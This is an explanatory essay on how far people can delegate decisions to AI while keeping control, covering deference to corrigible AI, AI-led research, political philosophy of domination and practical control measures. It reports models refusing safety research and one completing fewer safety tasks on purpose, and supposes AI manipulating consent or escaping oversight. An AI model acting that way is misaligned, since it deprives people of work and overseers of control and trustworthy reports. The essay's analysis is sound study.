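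People would then still formally choose what future to aim for and be able to change their choice, but the AI's actions might determine much of that future before they decided. Greenblatt suggests that the AI could gain time by making agreements with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them or campaigning for new policies. Any of these might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but they would also affect who holds power afterwards. If an AI helped one government cripple every rival's AI projects, people could still debate how to govern the Earth, but that government would have much more say than the others.

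AI would also give people the list of options for the reserved decisions and much of their information about them. People could end up choosing from a few options after AI has ruled out the rest, like the council that debates three bus networks after the system has eliminated 997.

The AI would even have some influence over when people can overrule it, because Greenblatt imagines it clarifying what corrigibility requires in unclear cases. For example, a president might order it to halt a project while the legislature orders it to continue, or it might receive an order that would leave a city open to attack.

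Under full deference, humans stay free to make the reserved decisions mainly because the AI's goals favor it. Elected governments already depend similarly on armies that choose not to overthrow them. But many soldiers would have to agree to a coup, while thousands of copies of one AI system might all make the same choice.

The best reason to think people could let AI set strategy and still keep control of it is that obedience is easier to check than strategy. People may have no idea whether an AI's ten-year plan is wise, but they can see whether it stops when they tell it to. They could test this often and require the AI to postpone irreversible choices. Such tests are weaker evidence of whether the AI would obey an order it considers disastrous, which is when corrigibility matters most. People also seem more likely to keep control through a few months of emergency than through decades in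 which AI makes every strategic choice and they get out of practice.

Which people the AI obeys also matters. Greenblatt has in mind "some group of humans" or an institution that humans ultimately run, such as part of the US government. People would then still decide humanity's future, but most of the world's population would have no part in the decision.

### Whether trusting AI with this means trusting it with everything

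The safety of later AI is one of the hardest problems to judge, and a mistake there could be worse than almost any other. If someone defers to AI on that problem, insisting on human judges, planners or tax officials may then seem inconsistent. Deferring on it could also give AI more direct influence over other decisions. If later AI systems end up making most decisions, the AI that shaped their aims will influence all of those decisions, even if nobody ever agrees to delegate them to it.

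The charge of inconsistency depends partly on the ability model, which is unreliable for AI. A system that designs excellent safety experiments may know very little about a neighbourhood and its bus stop. People might also defer to AI on safety because they are desperate, which doesn't commit them to deferring on other decisions. The council is under no such pressure to let AI decide about its bus stops.

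People can also limit their trust to tasks where they can check the result or undo it.

| Task | Can people check the result? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault in a model | Yes, by testing the model on new examples | Yes, if they keep the old model |
| Choosing which safety research to do | Partly, once the results come in | Mostly, but they can't get the time back |
| Deciding when to build a more capable system | Hardly at all in advance | Perhaps not, once others know how to build it |
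| Deciding how to govern the world | No, because people disagree about what counts as a good result | Perhaps not |

A cautious company could delegate the first task freely, delegate the second under supervision, and leave the other two to people. Automating alignment research therefore doesn't seem to commit people to delegating everything else. This is a much weaker defence of full deference, because full deference includes delegating the third task.

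People could test each new system on each kind of task before relying on it, however much they trusted the AI that built it. That works for tasks like drawing up rosters, where people can check the results, but a subtle difference between the system's aims and theirs might appear only in decisions they can't check.

People may also keep a decision because they think it is theirs to make, regardless of how well AI would make it.

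### Which problems can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse consider what else people might leave to later AI. They argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This would raise large problems, including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a scramble for resources in space and the question of what people owe to digital minds.

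MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against concentrating on aligning AI and leaving it to solve all other problems. They accept that some problems can wait, but think others will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them, or that the best chance to deal with them will have passed by then. For example, a rule that stops a small group from using AI to seize power has to exist before any group is able to do it. Such a rule may also be easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who would be in a position to break it.

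If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, leaving far less time to think of a way out.

Someone who prefers to wait could answer that AI advisers would be faster too. An adviser that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does a year's work in 12 days, so people who spend this year on a problem may only be saving the AI a couple of weeks. This is a good reason to postpone questions in moral philosophy, as long as nobody acts irreversibly on the wrong answer in the meantime. But it isn't a reason to postpone a problem that arises before such advisers exist. Faster thinking also helps less when people have to negotiate a treaty or staff a new inspectorate, which takes months or years.

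The order in which AI acquires skills also matters. If it learns to design weapons before it can give good advice about controlling them, people will have to deal with those weapons without the help they were waiting for. They also can't rely on a trustworthy AI to work out how to build the first one.

### How much AI research AI already does

Companies have already delegated a good deal of AI research to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much of this work AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised that work. The estimate relied partly on AI, because Anthropic had its own models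 rate who led which work.

A 26% share need not make research much faster. If that work had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company found that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The comparison is rough because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

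Outsiders find it hard to check such claims. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Even researchers at the two organisations, who had seen that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

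AI seems to do best at research where people can measure the results. For example, it can design good experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Because the test had only eight problems, the true advantage in computing could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

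### Judging which research is worth doing

Models are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

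A model that guessed would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, give or take 5. Fable 5 got about 55, which is only slightly better than luck might explain.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are good. A model that spotted something they had all missed would lose points. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, so people would probably agree less often on an ordinary pair. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

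*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this is true of AI safety too, people can still usefully help set the direction of research, even where AI does most of the work.

People may not keep their advantage in research judgment for long. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step in a project is a narrower task than deciding which project deserves a year of work.

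An AI may also fail to do safety research that it is capable of doing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, it found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). More worryingly, GPT-6 Astra completed about 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research, according to *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), SnipVote's summary of an OpenAI report. People who planned to defer to such a system would need to know why it completed fewer of these tasks.

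### Anthropic's delay

People at AI companies still decide when to train the next model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

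The six-week delay may do little to slow dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and it excludes any benefit from the extra safety work.

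Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If the company continued this practice as AI took over the research, the forecasters expect that the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This shorter pause would achieve more than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new model.

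Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to study each AI system before it helped to build another. The aim is to prevent AI systems from each building the next without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

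Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time people need. Amodei believes that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small" without stopping development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution are enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping with the research, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China to slow down for that long. Greenblatt's trusted AI might be able to help negotiate such an agreement, but by the time it could, most of the years the agreement was meant to provide would be gone.

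## Whether it matters who decides if the results are good

Suppose the safety work succeeds and the city gets a highly competent planning system with good aims. The buses are cheap and punctual, the stop that dialysis patients use stays open, and residents like their city more than their parents did. But nobody in the city sets the network's aims any more, and nobody could change them. Philosophers disagree about whether the residents have lost anything.

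### If only results count

People who care only about results can begin by pointing out how often humans have been wrong about morality. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) notes that medieval Europeans watched torture as entertainment and that slavery had the full support of law and custom in the American South until about 150 years ago. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to make no such mistakes. No ethical theory has majority support even among philosophers, so most of them must be wrong.

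Bostrom proposes a "principle of epistemic deference", under which people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible" because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics. He applies this to values as well as facts, because locking today's values into a powerful AI would also lock in today's errors. People would instead give the AI an abstract standard, such as what they would want if they were better informed, and leave it to work out what meets it.

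This principle is about what to believe, and concluding that the AI should rule takes a further step. Some writers come close to taking that step for human experts. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters are so incompetent that societies may restrict who takes part in politics. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes rule by a superintelligence as the extreme form of the same argument. Defenders of such rule can add that adults already live under courts, police forces and central banks that override their wishes, usually because most people fare better that way.

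This view is most persuasive when the results differ a lot. If an AI health ministry would prevent 10,000 deaths a year that an elected minister would not, anyone who kept the minister would have to explain to the families why self-government was worth those deaths.

A common reply is that the people supposedly unfit to govern would also have to build and choose the AI. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it doesn't show that the residents have lost anything if the choice turned out well.

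Even then, the philosopher David Estlund argues, superior knowledge doesn't by itself give someone the right to give orders. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to force the patient to eat it.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows more deference to experts. It holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by using their own judgment. They needn't understand its reasoning, although Rost points out that they must be able to judge its record. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. For example, many people would let an AI choose their medicine but not their spouse, even if it would choose a better spouse than they would. The theory doesn't settle whether choosing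 a city's aims is more like choosing a medicine or choosing a spouse.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known argument that good treatment isn't enough to make someone free. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a slave in ancient Rome whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because the slave could do these things only while the master allowed it. Shand (2014), reviewing Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, compares this to a horse that goes where it likes while a rider sits on its back, able to pick up the reins at any moment.

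Pettit calls this kind of freedom non-domination. *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving or manipulating the person about it. An agent can dominate someone without using this power. In 1766, for example, the British Parliament repealed a hated tax on its American colonies but declared that it still had the right to tax them, and the colonists objected to the declaration.

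By this standard, a planning system that can reroute every bus as it sees fit is a master, no matter how good its routes are. Rost draws the same conclusion about a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that citizens can't effectively challenge.

Much of the example's force may come from the fear that the master will change. If an AI had a 1% chance each year of becoming unkind, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. People who care only about results should also worry about that. To find out whether domination is bad in itself, we have to imagine that the AI could never become unkind. The slave's position still seems unenviable, but the example is then less convincing because it is hard to forget that real slavery was cruel.

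Some critics object that a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person, so nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. But Pettit asks only for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law and custom can provide that without making interference impossible.

Pettit also accepts that people need a powerful state, as long as they share control over it. An AI that residents could overrule might therefore not be their master. Rost doubts that people could keep such control over a vastly more capable system, because they would need to recognise when it had treated them arbitrarily. They might not need to recognise this to switch it off, but a council that can only keep or cancel the whole system has much less control than one that can also challenge the closure of a single stop.

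The philosopher Niko Kolodny has a different explanation of what is wrong with having a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks people have a claim against being the inferior of another individual, natural person. On this view, ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. An AI isn't a natural person either, so under his theory residents seem to have no complaint if one AI rules all of them equally.

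| Who runs the city well | Results only | Pettit | Kolodny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind human dictator | No loss | Residents have a master | Residents have a superior |
| A kind AI that nobody can overrule | No loss | Residents have a master | Probably no superior |
| Many AI systems and firms, with nobody in charge | No loss | Perhaps no master | Probably no superior |

The last row most closely resembles gradual disempowerment. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, although laws, norms and poverty can make it easier for them to do so. Pettit finds it implausible that people should object to every impersonal force they don't control, since they would then have to regulate changes in their language. But residents of a city that nobody controls may still mind that they can't control it, so lacking control may be a problem even when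 no one dominates them.

### Rule by algorithm

Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that a public procedure with power over people's lives is legitimate only if they can take part in it and understand it. "Algocracy" means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information for decisions and limit how people can take part. Heavy reliance on algorithms makes participation and understanding harder, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good and people have no master.

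Danaher rejects the view that only results count, because that view might justify treating witnesses cruelly if doing so led to more accurate verdicts. But a procedure that treats everyone with respect is also unacceptable if it reliably leads to disaster, so Danaher weighs procedures and results together.

Amazon's warehouses show how people can lose their understanding of a system while it improves. Staff used to keep similar items together, so anyone could learn where the books were. Now Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which saves space and time. Workers know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but they need the software to find anything.

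Danaher argues that a rough idea of this kind isn't enough in government. Taxpayers who know only that an algorithm picks likely tax evaders can't challenge the factors that led it to pick them. They need to know enough to dispute those factors, though they don't need to follow every calculation.

Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of such systems. These systems may catch more tax evaders than an understaffed office can, and careful design might make them less biased than officials, so giving them up could be worse than accepting some loss of participation.

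Human government is often opaque too. Even before tax offices had computers, few residents could explain how theirs chose whom to audit. Today's AI can answer questions about a decision in plain language, unlike the data-mining systems that worried Danaher, though its explanation may not give the real reasons. If AI became good at explaining its decisions, residents might understand the bus plan better than before but still have no part in making it.

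### Supporting roles in the Culture

In his Culture novels, the science fiction writer Iain M. Banks imagined a society governed by superintelligent machines called Minds, which also run its ships and cities. Its people are healthy and beautiful, have everything they need, live for about 400 years and do more or less as they please. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale.

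In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Minds have taken the role of main character from the people of the Culture. People who want something ask a Mind, which provides it. They can play hard games, but the outcomes have no lasting consequences. Yudkowsky compares this to C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, in which four children help defeat a witch whom the lion Aslan could have defeated without them.

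Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds above them, and expects them to prefer it. He would like people to grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them and then decide what kind of future to create. He isn't arguing against superintelligence, but he thinks the first one should, if possible, have no feelings or experiences, so that people would not have created a new kind of being to take their place.

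Banks wrote that the Culture's people had one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within, "the urge not to feel useless". They try to satisfy it by helping less advanced societies, but Yudkowsky objects that a Mind could do this better and faster. The same objection would apply to jobs that people invent to give one another a sense of purpose.

One reader defended the Minds by arguing that people need protection from others who seek power and glory. Someone who cares only about results could add that Yudkowsky's comparison is unrealistic, because the Minds produce the Culture's wealth. If people can't have the Culture's comforts without its Minds, the fact that they would prefer to doesn't show how much comfort they would give up to be rid of the Minds.

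Most people already have little influence over humanity's future. Someone with one vote among 50 million has almost no influence over their country, let alone civilisation, and may personally lose very little if AI takes over. But they would no longer belong to a group that decides its own future. They may care about this as fans care whether their team wins, even though they don't play. Others may not care, and it is hard to show that they are mistaken.

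People may also care more about directing their own lives than about directing history. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about a well-treated humanity that never regains control, argues that people's decisions could still be their own. A superintelligence might set the conditions of life without coercing people, just as the laws of physics govern their every movement without coercing them. Unlike the laws of physics, though, a superintelligence could have intentions and change them, so it could be a master in Pettit's terms. The post still treats the outcome as a serious loss, because people would receive only a tiny share of the universe's resources and could never become the equals of the AI systems in charge.

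### When delegating is itself a choice

Someone who asks a friend to plan a holiday hasn't lost any agency if they wanted a surprise. A society might likewise decide, after a fair debate, to leave its government to AI. Overriding that choice in the name of self-government would be odd. How far the choice excuses what follows depends on whether people can reverse it, whom it binds and how they made it.

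Consent that people can withdraw is the easiest to defend. If the council can stop using its planning system next year and run the buses well enough without it, the residents still control their network, even if that never happens. But as skills fade and people lose economic and political leverage, the right to withdraw may become too hard to use.

Consent that people can't withdraw is much harder to defend. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a free society shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, because the contract would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Pettit also says, in the interview with Mounk, that a contract signed years ago doesn't make it acceptable for one side to dominate the other now. On this view, an AI government that people chose unanimously but could never remove would still be their master. Someone who cares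 only about results might answer that an irreversible choice can be wise. People commit themselves for good reasons, for example to stop a future majority from abolishing elections.

Later generations don't consent to decisions made before they were born. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to work out that every law should expire after 19 years. Few countries have gone that far. Every generation inherits a language, a constitution and a street plan that it didn't choose, but it can usually change them. Even if everyone in 2040 wanted to hand power permanently to AI, someone born in 2060 would inherit an arrangement that neither they nor their children could change.

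AI could also influence whether people consent to give it power. If it lied to persuade them, almost everyone would agree that their consent was worthless. But it might get the same result without lying, by answering millions of questions a day with slightly more about politicians' failures than their successes. Outside influence alone doesn't invalidate a preference, since parents, schools and advertisers shape preferences too. A reasonable test is whether people can still hear good arguments against the AI from sources it doesn't control, and whether they could act on them.

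In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that this problem can arise even if an AI does exactly what people intend. The AI's suggestions partly shape what people intend, so an AI that aims only to satisfy their intentions may gradually narrow the options they consider. Suppose a council asks an AI to recommend a bus plan every year and always sincerely wants the plan it recommends. The council gets what it wants each time, but its members stop thinking of plans the AI hasn't suggested.

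Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the loss with simulations in simple environments, which show that it can happen but not how common it would be among people. They propose that AI should preserve people's long-term agency as a separate goal, and that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether an action preserves it. An AI might then refuse to recommend a bus plan until the councillors had drawn up their own. Some councillors would appreciate this, but others would question the AI's right to decide how much practice they needed.

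### Whether people would agree to it

In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans supported cutting the number of members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom were against it. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

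This doesn't mean that half of Europeans wanted AI to govern them. The proposal in the question would have kept some human representatives, and some people may have said yes mainly because they disliked the politicians they had. When the university asked in 2019 whether AI should make important decisions about running the country, only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour.

An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich also suggests that people prefer AI to work alongside politicians. They asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants considered decisions by AI alone less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When politicians and AI decided together, participants judged the process and its results about as favourably as when politicians decided alone, but thought citizens had less say.

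All three surveys predate ChatGPT, so most respondents had never talked to an AI that could discuss policy. They may since have become more willing to let AI govern, or more worried about it. Respondents also weren't asked whether they would want to be able to take the power back, and what their answers would justify depends heavily on that.

### Acting on what people would want

Some researchers hope that AI could follow people's deeper wishes without excluding the people themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these wishes were predictable and broadly agreed with one another.

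Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

The gap between a decision and a volition can be much larger than this. Yudkowsky calls it short if a person would readily agree once someone explained the reasons, medium if they would need a long education first, and long if their present self would find the result incomprehensible. The AI would also consider how strong and clear preferences are, not just how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It would need much more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something.

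Yudkowsky also wanted to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". As people grew wiser, their decisions and their volitions would converge, and eventually they could settle matters by direct vote. Until then, if people would predictably be horrified later by what they want now, their later judgment could override their present wishes.

The two aims conflict when real people disagree with their imagined, wiser selves. Suppose the residents vote to keep private cars in the city centre, and the AI predicts that after 50 years of reflection they would be appalled by this. It could ban the cars to follow what it takes to be their deeper wish, or respect the vote and leave them in charge. A ban would rest on the AI's prediction about people who don't exist, so even if the prediction was correct, the actual residents would not have made the decision.

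Yudkowsky accepted this kind of objection in ordinary life. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should let him have his way, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thought different precautions should apply to a superintelligence, which could predict much better and also grant much more dangerous wishes. But anyone who controlled a superintelligence could use the same reasoning to justify overruling people for their own good.

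One possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. This veto would protect the agency of people alive today, but it might also protect their prejudices. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including parts of it that most people now consider progress.

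Bostrom points out the process is meant to run once and then replace itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes favour. This could be a paternalistic AI, a democratic world government or nothing at all. People could therefore get self-government back only if the AI concluded that they would want it. The programmers would also decide for everyone else how to extrapolate people's wishes and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, described the proposal as unfinished and said it might not survive another year.

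### Taking moral answers on trust

Mathematicians can accept Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to follow it, because computers have checked every step. Whether people could accept an AI's moral conclusions in the same way depends partly on whether there is a correct answer for it to find. *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that one grand moral theory was waiting to be discovered, and expected people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If he is right, people who ask an AI for the answer are asking it to make that decision.

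Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral testimony, which means accepting a moral view because someone else holds it. Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Something seems wrong with this, although nobody would object if she had taken the friend's word for a train time.

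Hills argues that Eleanor may have moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain why in their own words, apply the reasons to new cases, and justify themselves to the people they affect. An official who tells a dialysis patient that the stop must close because the AI considers this fair may be right, but hasn't given the patient a reason why it is fair.

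Sarah McGrath pointed out that discomfort with relying on experts for moral answers is hard to explain if moral facts exist, because people rely on experts for other kinds of facts all the time. She suggests that the trouble may be identifying the experts. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they have no independent way to check a moral expert's answers.

Some of the discomfort seems to remain even when an adviser is provably reliable. Robert Howell (2014) imagines an app called Google Morals, which gives the correct answer to any moral question. Howell suggests that relying on it still seems wrong because of what this shows about the user's character. A person who needs an app to tell them not to humiliate a colleague lacks some of the feelings and habits of a good person, and using the app may keep them from developing these.

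Critics think this gives too much weight to the user's moral development and too little to everyone else. David Enoch (2014) argues that someone who knows that another person's moral judgment is more reliable should sometimes defer to it, because refusing puts others at greater risk of being wronged. Suppose a minister gets 70% of hard moral questions right and an adviser gets 90% right. A minister who refuses to defer makes three times as many mistakes, and those mistakes harm other people. Paulina Sliwa (2012) also defends moral testimony, noting that people often have good reasons to ask for moral advice, such as the worry that their own interests have biased them.

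Enoch's argument seems right when the adviser's reliability is known, the decision is urgent and a mistake would be terrible for others. But the minister may not know how reliable an AI is. If there is an even chance that it is right 90% of the time or only 40%, it will be right 65% of the time on average, and the minister does better alone. Its past answers help the minister judge its reliability only if the minister can tell which of them were correct. An AI could also build an excellent record by persuading people afterwards that it had been right.

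An adviser that gave its reasons would avoid most of the problems that Hills and Howell describe. People could argue with it, test its principles on other cases and come to understand the answer for themselves. In the bus stop case, AI could work out who would have to walk further and show the councillors that they had given similar patients more weight in another district. The councillors could check both claims, but they would still have to decide how much the patients' longer walk should count against everyone else's faster ride, and no proof checker could confirm that they had got it right.

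### A long reflection

If people need time to work out what they value, they could postpone irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period thinking about what kind of future would be best before committing to one. He calls this period the "Long Reflection". William MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and stresses that societies should keep experimenting with different ways of life, so that better values have a chance to spread through persuasion.

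The loss from a delay would be small compared with what is at stake. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe makes about one in five billion of the galaxies people might ever reach unreachable each year. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would put one in five million out of reach. People wouldn't have to wait for new medicines or cheaper energy, because they would be postponing only irreversible choices, such as who owns other star systems or whether to hand government permanently to AI.

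The economist Robin Hanson called the proposal a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argued that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would require a powerful world government, which might suppress disagreement and never allow the reflection to end. People used to long debates under one authority might also come to think more alike without becoming wiser. MacAskill recognises the related paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent others from locking in their values.

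The reflection might also not lead to agreement. After a thousand years, some people might still want to fill the galaxy with happy minds while others wanted to leave it untouched. They could perhaps divide the galaxy, but not if one side considered the other's plan an atrocity. And if everyone used the same AI advisers, agreement could reflect the advisers' influence as much as the strength of the arguments.

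People might ask an AI to guard the reflection instead of creating a world government. The AI would let them live and argue as they liked, and intervene only to stop someone from making an irreversible choice for everyone. Pettit describes someone with similar power, a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could close any of them. If people could dismiss the AI, a faction with enough support could end the reflection at any time. If they couldn't, the AI would be their master, though with a much narrower job than governing them.

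## What human control can consist of when machines act

A shepherd with a sheepdog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Chin and colleagues use this example to show that people can control something without making every decision about it. On their account, the shepherd must be able to set and change goals, notice and respond to what is happening, and cope with obstacles. The dog's aims must also be close enough to the shepherd's. A city that lets AI run its buses needs the same things to keep control of them.

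### Goals, limits and reserved decisions

The council can set the goal and let the system work out how to reach it. Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations let AI set low-level operational goals, provided people check them, but use it only as an adviser on strategic ones. Mistakes in a strategy take longer to show, and AI has fewer past strategies to learn from. Setting the goal keeps the council in control of the direction. However, people need time to argue about what the network is for, and the approach fails if the goal is so vague that the system has to fill it in.

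Limits are often easier to check than goals. If an AI planning bus routes must keep every home within 400 metres of a stop, anyone with a map can confirm that it has. But a limit protects only what somebody thought to include, so the AI could meet this limit and still send only one bus a day.

When the council reserves a decision, it also keeps the choice itself. It stays practiced in making such choices, and residents have someone to hold responsible. Reserving a decision takes staff time, and the result may be worse if the system would have chosen better. A reservation can fail if the system makes many small decisions that add up to a large one. Suppose the council reserves any closure that affects more than 50 passengers a day. The system could close ten stops with 40 passengers each, and 400 people would lose their stop without a vote. A yearly limit on the total would prevent this. The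 council might also ask its own engineers for at least one option, so that it isn't choosing only among the system's proposals.

### Vetoes

A veto lets people stop a plan but not steer it. Using it takes time and attention, and it fails if people don't look at what they are approving. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea held a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly helped write. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

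Even an attentive council's veto may be weak if rejecting a plan would leave the council badly off. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem in 1978. Suppose the council wants 100 buses and dislikes a surplus as much as an equal shortage. If a veto would leave the city with 60 buses, the council should accept any proposal up to 140. If it would leave the city with 95, the council should accept no more than 105. The council has the same legal right in both cases, but a system that proposed as many buses as the council would accept could get 35 more in the first case.

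### Mandates that expire

The council could give the system authority for two years and let that authority lapse unless councillors vote to renew it. Britain has long used this method to control its army. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the law that governs the armed forces still expires unless Parliament renews it, with a new act every five years.

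Expiry dates give people regular chances to change the terms, but every renewal takes work. A city with 1,000 one-year mandates would have to review four every working day, and officials would probably start to approve them automatically. Longer terms for minor tasks would leave more time for the important ones. A mandate can also lapse by accident. And an expiry date does little good if the city can't run its buses without the system, because the council then has to renew the mandate even if it dislikes the results.

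People can give AI agents authority for short periods. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that in high-stakes fields such as health care, an agent should get access to sensitive systems only for the task at hand. An automatic circuit breaker would withdraw that access early if the agent behaved suspiciously.

### Independent advice and a fallback

Independent advisers, such as human experts or an AI system from another supplier, help the council judge plans it couldn't assess alone. Suppose one plan in ten contains a serious error and the adviser misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all plans get through with a serious error. If the adviser runs on the same underlying model as the system that wrote the plans and misses 60% of the errors, 6% of plans do. A second opinion costs money, and the council still needs someone who can tell which adviser is right when they disagree.

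Vetoes and expiry dates are both more useful if the city can run the buses without the system. Ten planners who each work 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour would cost $800,000 a year. If a year without buses would cost the city $40 million, keeping the planners is worthwhile as insurance when the chance of needing them is above 2% a year. They would need real work to stay competent, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that AI could do more efficiently. A fallback like this is easy to cut from a budget because in most years nobody needs it.

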